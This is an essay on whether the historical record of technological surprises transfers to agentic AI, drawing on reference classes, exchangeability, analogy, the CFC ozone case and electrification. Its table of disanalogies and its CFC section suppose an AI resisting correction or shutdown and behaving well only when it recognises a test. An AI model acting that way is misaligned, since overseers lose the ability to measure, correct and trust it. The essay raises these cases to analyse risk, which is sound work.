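# Whether base rates of past technological surprise transfer to agentic AI

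## What a record of technological surprises is, and when it applies to something new

A technological surprise is an effect of a technology, harmful or beneficial, that its makers and regulators did not foresee. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The engineers who built the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, meant it mainly for sharing computers, but its users turned it into a mail service. New technologies have brought both kinds of surprise so regularly that some people use past surprises to estimate how artificial intelligence will turn out. They look for a base rate, which is how often something has happened among past cases of a given kind. The reference class is the set of cases counted, and transfer means using the base rate as an estimate for a new case.

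The new case here is agentic AI, meaning AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, choosing actions and using tools with little supervision. An example is a system that, when asked to repair a program, reads the files, runs tests and rewrites code for hours on its own. The definition excludes a chatbot that answers one question and stops.

### The argument from history

The press carries an optimistic version of this reasoning every few weeks. Schlott (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Is Scary*, a November commentary for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, grants that AI threatens to upend how people live, work and think, but finds history "a helpful guide for what can often feel like unprecedented times". The title continues, "History Reminds Us That Tech Makes Lives Better, Not Worse". Other writers focus on past alarms. Kitson (2026), in *Don't panic! It's always been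 like this!*, describes a long run of needless panic, including 1940s newspaper articles that called the first electronic computers "the controlled monster" and warned that they might reduce humanity to "degenerate serfs". Jassem (2026), in *Why the hubbub about AI is nothing new*, makes a similar point about politicians and regulators, arguing that game-changing technologies have always vexed them.

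Written out in full, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have feared many new technologies, and most of the fears came to nothing.
2. The unforeseen benefits of technology have outweighed the unforeseen harms.
3. No technology has destroyed civilisation.
4. So AI will probably go well.

The first premise is ambiguous because a fear can fail either by not stopping a technology or by turning out to be wrong. Transformer's *History suggests the AI backlash will fail* follows complaints about new media from Filippo de Strata, a monk and scribe who railed against printers in fifteenth-century Venice, to the alarms over television, the internet and smartphones. It concludes that such complaints have mostly failed to stop a technology from spreading, which leaves open whether the protesters were right about the effects. De Strata also feared for his living as a copyist,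 and he had some reason to.

To draw a conclusion about AI from these three premises, we need a fourth, that AI is the same sort of case as the technologies counted. A columnist in The Washington Times (May 2026) makes this premise explicit. The columnist agrees with critics that AI will bring disparities in wealth and opportunity, because progress has always brought them, and sees no reason to expect AI to differ. The same premise can therefore support a gloomy forecast just as well as a cheerful one.

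Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, think that much of the public debate over AI rests on assumptions of this kind. They study whether advanced AI will transform society at all, a question they treat as prior to whether it will do good or harm. The two camps they describe, "transformationalists" and "skeptics", disagree more about how technological change has worked in the past and how far ahead anyone can predict it than about the technology itself.

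### The reference-class problem

Suppose an insurer wants to know whether John Smith, a fifty-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, will live to sixty-one. Perhaps 85 in 100 fifty-year-old Englishmen do, but only 40 in 100 people with tuberculosis. Smith also belongs to many other groups, such as the people of his town or the sons of long-lived fathers, and each has its own survival rate. The insurer can't tell from the figures which group is the right one to use. Narrowing the group doesn't solve this, because the more closely its members resemble Smith, the fewer of them there are, and the group of people exactly like Smith contains only him.

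The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described this difficulty, known as the reference-class problem, in 1949. The example of Smith and his illness comes from Hájek's *The reference class problem is your problem too*. Philosophers had usually seen it as a problem, often a fatal one, for frequentism, which identifies probability with frequency. Hájek argues that rival interpretations have their own versions of the problem, including subjectivism, which treats a probability as a person's degree of belief. A forecaster who says "this is only my personal estimate" therefore still faces the problem.

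Like Smith, agentic AI fits several descriptions, and each suggests a different set of past cases to compare it with. It is software, and firms sell it. It may also be a general-purpose technology, meaning one that, like electricity, people use across most of the economy and that prompts further inventions. In some respects it resembles an employee or an animal more than a machine. People have drawn very different lessons from the cases they favour. Fisher and Severini recall the historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 took the doubling rate of coal extraction as a pattern for technological change in general. By 1909 he expected the rate of progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

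People also choose historical comparisons partly by taste. *Six Gutenberg Revolutions in a Row* (Liu, Palmer and Erkers, 2026) discusses Silicon Valley's current fondness for comparisons with the Renaissance and the age of empires. Palmer, a historian at the University of Chicago, calls history "a wide palette of alternatives" that people turn to in times of crisis; around the French Revolution, they began dressing as they imagined the ancient Romans had. A comparison chosen for its mood may still be a good one, but its popularity is not evidence that its base rate transfers.

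*A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) maintains that the reference-class problem "is not actually a problem". On this account, a probability is the output of a prediction method, and a good method is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities over a set of predictions add up to the number of events that occurred. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so forecasters pick one they expect to be calibrated on the cases of interest. An insurer, for example, can check which mortality table matched the deaths among its customers.

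The paper also calculates how far such a check can mislead. If a method's probabilities are too high by 0.2 on average over a whole population, its average error will come out below 0.05 in at most about a tenth of all possible samples of 200 predictions. With samples of 500, that share falls to 0.4 per cent. This is reassuring for insurers and weather services, but nobody has 200 scored predictions about how general-purpose technologies turned out, because there have been far fewer such technologies than that. The paper adds that past calibration indicates future calibration only where both sets of cases can be thought of as draws from the same population, which is exactly what is in dispute for AI.

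### Exchangeability

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave the idea of "the same sort of case" an exact form. A series of observations is exchangeable, for a given person, if the probability that this person assigns to a run of outcomes stays the same however one reorders it. In symbols, for every reordering σ of the numbers 1 to n,

P(X₁ = x₁, …, Xₙ = xₙ) = P(X₁ = x_σ(1), …, Xₙ = x_σ(n)).

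Treating coin flips as exchangeable means considering heads-heads-tails exactly as likely as tails-heads-heads, so that only the number of heads and tails matters. Past technologies and a new one are exchangeable for a given question if we judge that swapping them would not change our expectations.

De Finetti proved that a person who regards an endless series as exchangeable reasons as if every case shared one fixed but unknown chance. Learning from the record then means learning about that chance. If the person's initial uncertainty about it takes a standard mathematical form (a Beta distribution), and k of the first n cases went badly, the probability that the next one goes badly is

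(k + a) / (n + a + b),

where a and b express how likely bad and good outcomes seemed before any cases came in. Laplace's older version of the rule sets both to 1. Take fifty past technologies, none of which destroyed civilisation, and the rule yields 1/52 for the next one, or about 2 per cent. Someone who divides the same history more finely, into 150 technologies, gets 1/152, which is well under 1 per cent. So the third premise of the argument from history does produce a number, but the number depends on how one slices the past, and it presupposes that the new case belongs in the series.

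There is an old disagreement about what justifies assuming that cases are exchangeable. Huttegger (2016), in *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic*, contrasts de Finetti with a tradition that includes Laplace and the early work of the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. In that tradition, exchangeability is a requirement of reason, and a person with no evidence about the order of outcomes ought to treat all orders alike. De Finetti regarded it as a personal judgement about the structure of a situation, which presupposes knowledge of that situation. Ignorance about agentic AI would therefore be a reason to group it with past technologies such as the steam engine on the older view, but not on de Finetti's. On his view, a person who relies on the historical frequency while denying that the cases are alike is inconsistent.

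Forecasters have to account for known differences before they treat a new case as exchangeable with past ones. *Six Statistical Senses* (2022) explains that when people call the future exchangeable with the past, they typically mean that the uncertainty left after they have described the future's known characteristics as well as they can resembles past uncertainty. An insurer who knows that Smith has tuberculosis cannot ignore it and treat him as exchangeable with other Englishmen.

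In a 1938 passage quoted in *Separate Exchangeability as Modeling Principle in Bayesian Nonparametrics* (2021), de Finetti called full exchangeability a limiting case of an "analogy" between events. For more typical cases he developed a weaker relation, partial exchangeability, which covers trials of different types. His examples, according to *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics* (2024), include different coins, one coin tossed by two people, and tosses at different temperatures and air pressures. Under partial exchangeability, tosses of one coin are interchangeable with each other but not with tosses of another coin. The record of the first coin can still change expectations about the second if one thinks the two are similar, though Huttegger points out that this influence does not last very long.

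That probably describes past technologies and AI agents better than a single series does. It suggests using partial pooling, which combines the agents' own short record with the record of their class to make an estimate.

### Positive, negative and neutral analogies

Exchangeability defines what a person assumes when transferring a base rate, but it offers little help in deciding whether to make that assumption. The philosophy of analogy is more useful for that decision. In 1966 the philosopher of science Mary Hesse proposed setting out an analogy as a two-column table, with the familiar case (the source) in one column and the case in question (the target) in the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) applies the table to Thomas Reid's 1785 argument that other planets may have inhabitants. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis,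 have at least one moon and are subject to gravity. Since Earth supports life, the argument goes, Mars may too.

Hesse's scheme uses three terms that the economist John Maynard Keynes introduced in 1921. Known similarities make up the positive analogy, and known differences make up the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of facts about the source whose counterparts in the target nobody has yet established. Life on Mars was part of the neutral analogy in Reid's day, as is any conclusion that a person hopes to reach by analogy. When earlier technologies are compared with AI agents, the positive analogy includes the fact that firms build both for profit and cannot foresee every use. The negative analogy includes the fact that an electric motor, unlike an AI agent, does not choose its actions. The neutral analogy includes whether people will notice and repair the harms of agents in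 time, as they have often done with earlier technologies.

Hesse set three requirements for a good analogical argument. The source and target must share observable features. Those features must be causally connected to the feature being inferred. And the target must not turn out to lack any essential property of the source. For example, physicists once modelled heat conduction on fluid flow. When they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy no longer met the third requirement, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

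Critics find these requirements too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with the "electrical fluid" of the laboratory, and predicted that it would share a thirteenth, attraction to pointed rods. He knew of no causal link between the twelve properties and the thirteenth, but his argument was still a good one. The requirement about essential properties is also weak because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Among rectangles with a given perimeter, the square encloses the most area. This rightly suggests that among boxes with a given surface area, the cube encloses the most volume, even though rectangles and boxes differ in their number of dimensions, which seems like an essential difference.

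Even in a loosened form, the causal requirement shifts attention from how many past technologies went well to why they did. If a technology went well because people could always switch it off or withdraw it from sale, its success is evidence about AI agents only to the extent that people can do the same with them.

### Four quantities in one record

If a difference can be essential for one conclusion and irrelevant to another, then it is a mistake to ask whether "the record" as a whole transfers. The record contains at least four quantities:

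- the number of surprises that a technology brings;
- the harmful share, meaning the proportion of those surprises that do damage;
- the severity of the harms;
- the rate of correction, meaning how often people notice a harm, find its cause, and stop or repair it in time.

Two technologies can have the same high ratio of beneficial to harmful surprises and still do very different amounts of lasting damage. Suppose each produces nine beneficial surprises for every harmful one. The first produces 100 surprises, of which 10 are harmful. Each harmful surprise does one unit of damage, and people correct nine of the ten in time, which leaves one unit of lasting damage. The second produces 1,000 surprises, of which 100 are harmful. Each harmful surprise does five units of damage, and people correct only half of them in time, which leaves 250 units of lasting damage.

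This rough estimate multiplies the number of surprises by the share that are harmful, the average severity of those harms, and the proportion that people fail to correct. It assumes that people correct severe harms as often as mild ones, so it underestimates the harm from any technology whose worst harms are also the hardest to undo.

So a favourable ratio of benefits to harms, the second premise of the argument from history, is evidence only about the harmful share among the items on the list. A defender could reply that the premise is about total value rather than the number of surprises, and that the good surprises did more good than the bad ones did harm. That version accounts for severity, but only the severity of harms that have already happened, and a single very large loss could reverse the balance.

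The premise that no technology has destroyed civilisation is evidence about the most severe outcomes, though if one had, nobody would be left to record it. The premise about failed fears concerns predicted harms that did not occur. Surprises are effects that people did not predict, so a long list of false alarms has no direct bearing on any of the four quantities.

The quantities can vary independently, so a forecaster can judge AI exchangeable with earlier technologies on one but not on another. For example, a forecaster might accept that AI's surprises will be harmful about as often as those of earlier technologies, but doubt that people will correct them as reliably.

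### Five proposed disanalogies

A disanalogy is a difference between past cases and the new one that could change the outcome in question. Doubts about transferring the record to agentic AI mostly rest on five disanalogies, each of which would affect a different part of the record.

| Proposed disanalogy | The supposed difference | Quantity it would change |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | An agent selects its own means to an end, where a tool has effects only through its design and use | Harmful share, and perhaps severity |
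| Generality | One system serves almost any purpose, in almost any setting | Number of surprises |
| Speed of diffusion | Use spreads widely before the first effects become visible | Correction; also severity, because more people are exposed |
| Self-improvement | AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems | Severity, as systems grow more capable; also correction, as they change faster than people can study them |
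| Resistance to correction | A system may act to stop people from changing it or shutting it down | Correction |

These are still proposals, and some may belong to what Hesse calls the neutral analogy, though evidence could move them to the positive or negative analogy. It is also unclear whether they would make surprises better or worse overall, because generality multiplies pleasant surprises as well as nasty ones, and AI systems that do research might help people find and repair harms sooner.

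Some of the five proposed differences are not unique to AI. Electricity was also general. Animals choose their actions, and institutions have often fought off attempts to reform them, so some writers compare AI with living things and institutions as well as with tools. Correction stands out in the table because three of the five differences would change it. A ratio of benefits to harms, however favourable, does not measure correction.

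## CFCs and the ozone layer: correcting a substance that cannot act

In the 1920s household refrigerators used gases such as ammonia, sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, and a leak could kill a family. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, and two colleagues found a replacement among the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which are compounds of chlorine, fluorine and carbon. At a chemists' meeting in 1930 Midgley inhaled a lungful of the gas and blew out a candle with it to show, correctly, that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Over the next four decades manufacturers put CFCs into refrigerators, car air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. The gases leaked from all of these products and damaged the ozone layer.

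CFCs are a good model of a harmful surprise from an ordinary tool. The harm was severe and unintended, and people have largely stopped it. The case is therefore evidence about correction, which is where most of the proposed differences between agentic AI and past technologies would matter.

### Why the harm stayed invisible

CFCs damage the ozone layer for the same reason that they were safe in a kitchen. They react with almost nothing near the ground, so they don't poison anyone, but they don't break down either. Air currents eventually carry them into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom (Cl) takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (O₃) and then gives it up to a free oxygen atom (O):

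Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it in a different compound. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's ultraviolet-B radiation, which causes skin cancer, and a thinner layer lets more of it through.

Nobody standing beside a refrigerator could have noticed the damage, because it happened at least 15 kilometres overhead, years after the gas escaped, and no single leak caused any particular injury. Until the late 1950s, no instrument could detect CFCs at the tiny concentrations in ordinary air. The British scientist James Lovelock invented one that could, and on a voyage in the early 1970s he found a CFC throughout the air over the Atlantic. In his 1973 paper, he judged that such compounds posed "no conceivable hazard".

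Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, asked what happens to a gas that nothing near the ground destroys, and in 1974 they proposed the chlorine cycle described above. They predicted ozone loss from laboratory chemistry before anyone had observed it. They expected gradual thinning around the globe and did not foresee that the damage would first become obvious over Antarctica. In 1985 Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone above their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third.

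The theory had left out the effect of clouds over Antarctica. According to the Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that serves the ozone treaties, a ring of strong winds (the polar vortex) traps very cold air there each winter, and the clouds that form in this air amplify the destruction of ozone. Cloud particles convert inactive chlorine compounds into reactive ones, which destroy ozone when sunlight returns in spring.

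### The steps of correction, and how long they took

Correcting the harm took five steps. They overlapped, and several of them dragged on long after they had apparently finished.

| Step | What happened | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: observing the damage | Farman and colleagues report the ozone hole in 1985 | 57 years from the invention, 11 from the warning |
| Attribution: establishing the cause | Research flights in 1987 find reactive chlorine where ozone is missing; an international panel confirms the link in 1988 | 2 to 3 years from detection |
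| Authority: giving someone the power to act | Vienna Convention (1985), Montreal Protocol (1987, in force 1989) | 13 years from the warning to the Protocol |
| Substitute: finding something else that does the job | Firms begin looking in the 1970s and sell the main replacement refrigerant from about 1990 | About 15 years |
| Compliance: making sure people really stop | Rich countries end almost all CFC production by 1996, the rest by 2010 | 21 years from the Protocol's entry into force, with policing ever since |

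Governments acted while the science was still being worked out. The Vienna Convention recognised ozone depletion as a global problem (World Meteorological Organization [WMO], 2025) two months before the paper on the hole appeared. Negotiators adopted the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, while the research aircraft were still flying. They had a well-founded theory and an alarming observation, but no one had yet firmly connected the two. The original text required only a halving of CFC use by the end of the century, and governments turned this into a full phase-out in 1990 and 1992 as the evidence grew stronger.

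The substitutes for CFCs also needed correcting. Industry replaced CFCs partly with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone. But HFCs are very powerful greenhouse gases, as the International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes, and in 2016 governments agreed in Kigali to phase them down. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023. The gases had gone into mass use more than three decades earlier.

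Stopping production doesn't repair the ozone layer, because the chemicals already released remain in the atmosphere for decades. Scientists assess the recovery for WMO and the UN Environment Programme every four years. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment, which found that if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Antarctic ozone would then recover about 92 years after Molina and Rowland's warning. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's page *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) has an executive summary of the next assessment, but the full report isn't due until the end of 2026.

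Progress on this timescale is hard to see from one year to the next, and comparing only two years could wrongly suggest that the treaty is failing. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the large hole to an unusually powerful polar vortex, and cites an estimate that it would have covered about 3.5 million square kilometres more if ozone-destroying chemicals had stayed at their 2000 peak. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* notes that wildfires, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle also affect ozone. Scientists can separate these influences from the effect of chlorine only because they have decades of measurements.

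Those measurements are now at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing. Unrelated industries can also create new causes of ozone loss. *Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* models ambitious growth in launches and finds an ozone loss of 0.29 per cent across most of the globe, about as much as the layer has been regaining per decade.

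### Resistance by people and resistance by the technology

Correction met plenty of resistance, all of it from people. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, disputed the theory that they deplete ozone for more than a decade. In 1975 the company promised in newspaper advertisements to stop production if credible evidence showed that the gases were harmful, then maintained for years that the evidence was insufficient. It shelved its search for substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and resumed it only in 1986. In March 1988, days after the international panel reported, DuPont announced that it would stop producing CFCs.

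Some resistance was secret. In 2018 NOAA scientists reported that annual emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been some 13,000 tonnes higher since about 2012 than in the decade before, although countries were reporting almost no production. Researchers used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China, where campaigners found foam makers who admitted using the banned gas. The Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

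A quick response mattered because foam releases its gas slowly, so most of the damage would have come later. In the simulations reported in *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions*, ten years of illicit production for foam delayed the disappearance of the ozone hole by a few years, and continued emissions of 67,000 tonnes a year delayed it by well over a decade.

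The factories could hide their purchases but not the gas. CFC-11 drifts with the wind and has the same chemical signature wherever it comes from, and anyone downwind with the right instrument can measure it. People were trying to evade the treaty, but the gas itself did not respond to the ban, move to places without monitoring stations or become harder to detect once scientists began looking.

The same pattern recurred when regulators were surprised a second time, by a leak rate that could have been measured all along. The Protocol exempts CFCs and related substances used as feedstocks, the raw material for other chemicals. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) traces the exemption to an assumption that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports the paper's finding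 that the true figure is about 3.6 per cent, and that feedstock use grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024, although regulators had expected it to decline. Reimann and colleagues estimate that the leaks could delay recovery at middle latitudes by seven years, to about 2073. Their baseline differs from WMO's, so the seven years cannot simply be added to WMO's date of 2040.

Governments met in Kigali in November 2026 and discussed a gap between the reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, another potent greenhouse gas. They asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily, but, according to the Ozone Secretariat, they could not agree on new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade. They also heard that countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, and they approved $695 million for 2027 to 2029 to help developing countries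 comply. This money helps the treaty work by giving governments that might have refused to join a reason to take part.

CFCs could not resist correction, and they did not behave differently when scientists sampled the air. Living things can resist to some extent, because a population under attack can evolve defences. An AI agent might go further, for instance by behaving well whenever it recognised a test, which would make regulators' measurements unreliable. The CFC case is therefore good evidence that people can overcome commercial denial, and even fraud, when the thing they are trying to control is passive, but it provides no evidence about controlling something that can resist.

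Many harms from AI may persist only because a company profits from them and disputes the evidence of harm, as DuPont did with CFCs. For those harms, the ozone record is a fair guide to how correction happens and how long it takes.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are plain, the technology is so embedded in the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. General Motors and its partner DuPont would have lost only one promising product by giving up CFCs in 1930, but nobody had a reason to ask them to. By the time a reason emerged in 1974, whole industries depended on the gases.

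CFCs fit the dilemma well, but they also show how people can soften it. Theory predicted the damage eleven years before anyone observed it. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, years before it tackled refrigeration, because a pump or a different propellant could replace them. And governments did not have to settle everything in the 1987 treaty, because they could tighten it at later meetings. This is close to Collingridge's own recommendation to favour technologies and policies whose errors are quick to discover and cheap to correct.

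How much the same approach would help with AI agents depends partly on whether anyone can develop a theory of their behavior. Molina and Rowland could work out what happens to a chlorine atom because only a handful of reactions govern it, and chemists could measure each one in a laboratory. Nobody has a comparable theory that predicts what an AI agent will do in an unfamiliar setting from how it was trained. Without one, regulators would have to rely more on observing harm after it occurs, the side of the dilemma where correction is late and expensive.

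### What the success depended on

Slow correction worked for CFCs because the chemicals did not change. A molecule of CFC-11 released in 2018 had the same properties as one released in 1974, so four decades of research all applied to the same substance. AI companies replace their models within months, and a study of one model may be out of date before a regulator can act on it. If AI systems increasingly design their successors, the time between models could shrink further.

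The harm also built up gradually. Chlorine accumulated for decades before it passed a threshold and the ozone loss over Antarctica accelerated. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* calls the ozone hole a textbook example of an "unexpected and sudden" crossing of a planetary limit, but even the sudden phase lasted several years and began over an almost uninhabited continent. Some harms from AI might develop at that pace, such as a slow loss of skills among people who delegate their work. But an agent can break into a computer network in hours, too fast for a response like the Montreal Protocol, which came thirteen years after the warning about CFCs.

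Other conditions may carry over better. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, so negotiators had few parties to persuade, and only a few companies now build the most capable AI models. But a ban on making new models would not recall the ones that anyone can already download, just as a ban on making CFCs did not remove the gas already in the air. Unlike CFCs, which eventually break down, copies of a model last as long as somebody keeps them.

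Luck also played a part. Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that if industry had used bromine compounds instead of chlorine ones, the world would have faced a catastrophic ozone hole everywhere and in all seasons during the 1970s, before scientists could have understood it. Bromine destroys ozone far more efficiently than chlorine, atom for atom. Midgley and his colleagues knew nothing about ozone when they chose chlorine. A count of past technologies includes CFCs as one harm that people corrected, but the harm would have been much worse if a different refrigerant had happened to work slightly better.

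## Electrification: generality and the speed of adoption

CFCs were used in only a few kinds of product, so regulators could deal with them one at a time. Nobody in the 1880s could have listed all the future uses of electricity, which have included street lighting, aluminium smelting, lifts and computers. Electrification is therefore a test of two of the proposed differences between AI agents and earlier technologies, their generality and the speed of their diffusion. If generality alone made surprises unmanageable, the history of electricity should show it. People who expect AI to spread slowly enough for its harms to be noticed in time also often cite electrification, because factories took about forty years to gain much from the electric motor.

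### Forty years from the first motors to the modern factory

In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion to shorter shafts and from there to the machines, which had to stand in rows underneath. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks of this system. All the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. The holes that let belts pass between floors also let fire spread. When the engine broke down, work could stop in the entire factory.

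American manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, but most early users replaced only the engine. The owners of a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, installed motors in the basement near the old steam engines and connected the motors to the existing shafts, so that a single motor drove 1,200 looms. Later, factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. The shafts disappeared only with "unit drive", in which every machine has its own motor.

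Unit drive saved some energy, but its effect on how factories could be built and laid out mattered more. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that firms could build lighter, single-storey factories because the walls no longer had to carry heavy shafting. Managers could place machines in the order the work required, and change one department without shutting down the rest.

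American factories took decades to electrify. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* (Pethokoukis, 2023), electric motors supplied less than 5 per cent of their mechanical power at the turn of the century, more than half from around 1919, and nearly 80 per cent by 1929. Productivity growth also came late. Manufacturing output relative to labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright find that productivity growth accelerated in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

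The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known explanation for the delay in a 1990 article. Factories built for steam still worked, so replacing them was unprofitable. Electric factories also required architects and engineers who knew how to lay them out, and these specialists had to learn on the job, one project at a time. Electricity was also expensive until regional utilities cut their real prices during the First World War.

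Some of the surge in the 1920s had little to do with electricity. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and hourly wages had risen by 50 to 70 per cent relative to other prices, which gave employers new reasons to make each worker more productive. British factories started later but caught up with American ones by the end of the 1930s, since they could copy what Americans had learned by trial and error. Forty years is how long the change took in one country that went first, under particular conditions, so it is not a general rule.

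Electrification brought both unexpected benefits and unexpected harms. Most early buyers of motors did not foresee the biggest benefit, because they thought of electricity as a cheaper way to turn the same shafts. The early harms, mainly shocks and fires, appeared quickly. American insurers, engineers and architects agreed on a national electrical code in 1897, before most of the people whom bad wiring might have killed had any wiring. Only about 3 per cent of homes had electric light at the time.

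The optimistic case for AI depends on it spreading slowly, as electrification did, but slow adoption helps only with harms that appear early and on a small scale. CFCs also took decades to spread, and this did not reveal the damage to the ozone layer any sooner.

### How long technologies take to arrive

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) offers a broader base rate. It studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. In a draft of the same paper, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated that this lag was 4.3 years shorter for technologies invented ten years later, and that the trend began long before computers.

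In *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a 2026 working paper for the World Intellectual Property Organization, Fink, Menéndez and Raffo extend the method to 31 technologies and 139 countries. They find an average lag of 41 years, with enormous variation.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
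| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

AI is not among the 31 technologies, but we can apply the equation that Fink and colleagues fitted to them. If we date generative AI to the release of ChatGPT in 2022, the equation predicts a lag of about eight years. They also fitted the equation to only the technologies invented since 1990, and that version predicts about a year and a half. The second estimate looks more relevant because it uses recent cases, but there are only three of them, all generations of mobile network.

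The measured adoption lag also depends on the invention date chosen. Electric cars were on the road before 1900, and the 1973 invention date refers to a General Motors prototype. Dating AI from the first research programmes of the 1950s gives a much longer lag than dating it from ChatGPT.

The estimated lags also run only from invention to a country's first real adoption, which the researchers infer from the shape of the later growth in use, and not to the point where most firms use the technology well. Fink and colleagues measure depth of use separately. Developing countries have been getting new technologies sooner and sooner, but among technologies invented before 1990, the gap in use between developing and rich countries was wider for newer ones. Mobile networks reversed this pattern.

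On this record, new technologies now arrive much faster than electricity did. It is much less clear whether people also reorganise their work around them faster, though people often treat the two claims as the same.

### AI as normal technology

That gap is central to the influential argument of *AI as Normal Technology*, which Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that it will change society over decades, through the same slow channels as earlier tools. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so the word does not mean minor.

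Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's "AI as Normal Technology" separates four stages that people often blur when they talk about "AI progress". Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Adoption is the decision to use a product, and diffusion is its spread through the economy. Each stage has its own speed limit. As Narayanan told the publisher Tim O'Reilly, the pace of adoption depends on how fast people can change their behaviour and organisations can find new ways of doing business, and a better model does not by itself speed up either.

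Narayanan and Kapoor then argue that society can correct AI's harms. AI affects society only when people deploy it, and deployment passes through firms, professions, regulators and courts, which change slowly. Harms should therefore appear while use is still limited, and each institution has a chance to stop or repair them. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should aim for resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harm, and can do without drastic measures designed for a superintelligence. They present this picture as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

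*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) rejected the view, common among readers, that "normal" meant "predictable". Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that powerful technologies from the car to social media have had effects that nobody could have predicted from the technology alone, and that chatbots were already having such effects. AI companions and "AI psychosis", in which a flattering chatbot seems to feed a user's delusions, had surprised most observers. Some harms that experts had widely predicted, such as the manipulation of elections, had not appeared.

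Of the four quantities in the historical record, they accept that the number of surprises will be high and base their argument on correction. This is a more careful use of history than counting failed panics, but their own examples raise some doubt about the argument. Chatbots reached hundreds of millions of users less than three years after launch, and observers noticed the psychological effects only once use was that widespread. Institutions did not slow adoption, because people don't need permission from an employer or regulator to confide in a chatbot at home.

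By November 2026 the emphasis had shifted. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly its effects appear. They place themselves between people who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who want technology to fit existing institutions. They describe resilience as the most neglected defence.

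*AI as Normal Technology* uses the example of medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials take years. It argues that analysis should begin with this delay and turn next to how trials could be made faster. Slides by Narayanan of the same title summarize the advice to policymakers as "Improve resilience, promote diffusion."

That advice is reasonable, but following it would make AI adoption less like electrification. In the 1890s, old factories and a shortage of engineers slowed adoption without anyone choosing it. If governments and firms now remove the obstacles to adoption, they also shorten the period in which harms can surface at a small scale. The time for correction would then have to come from deliberate resilience, which Kapoor and colleagues themselves consider underdeveloped.

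### How widely and how deeply people use AI

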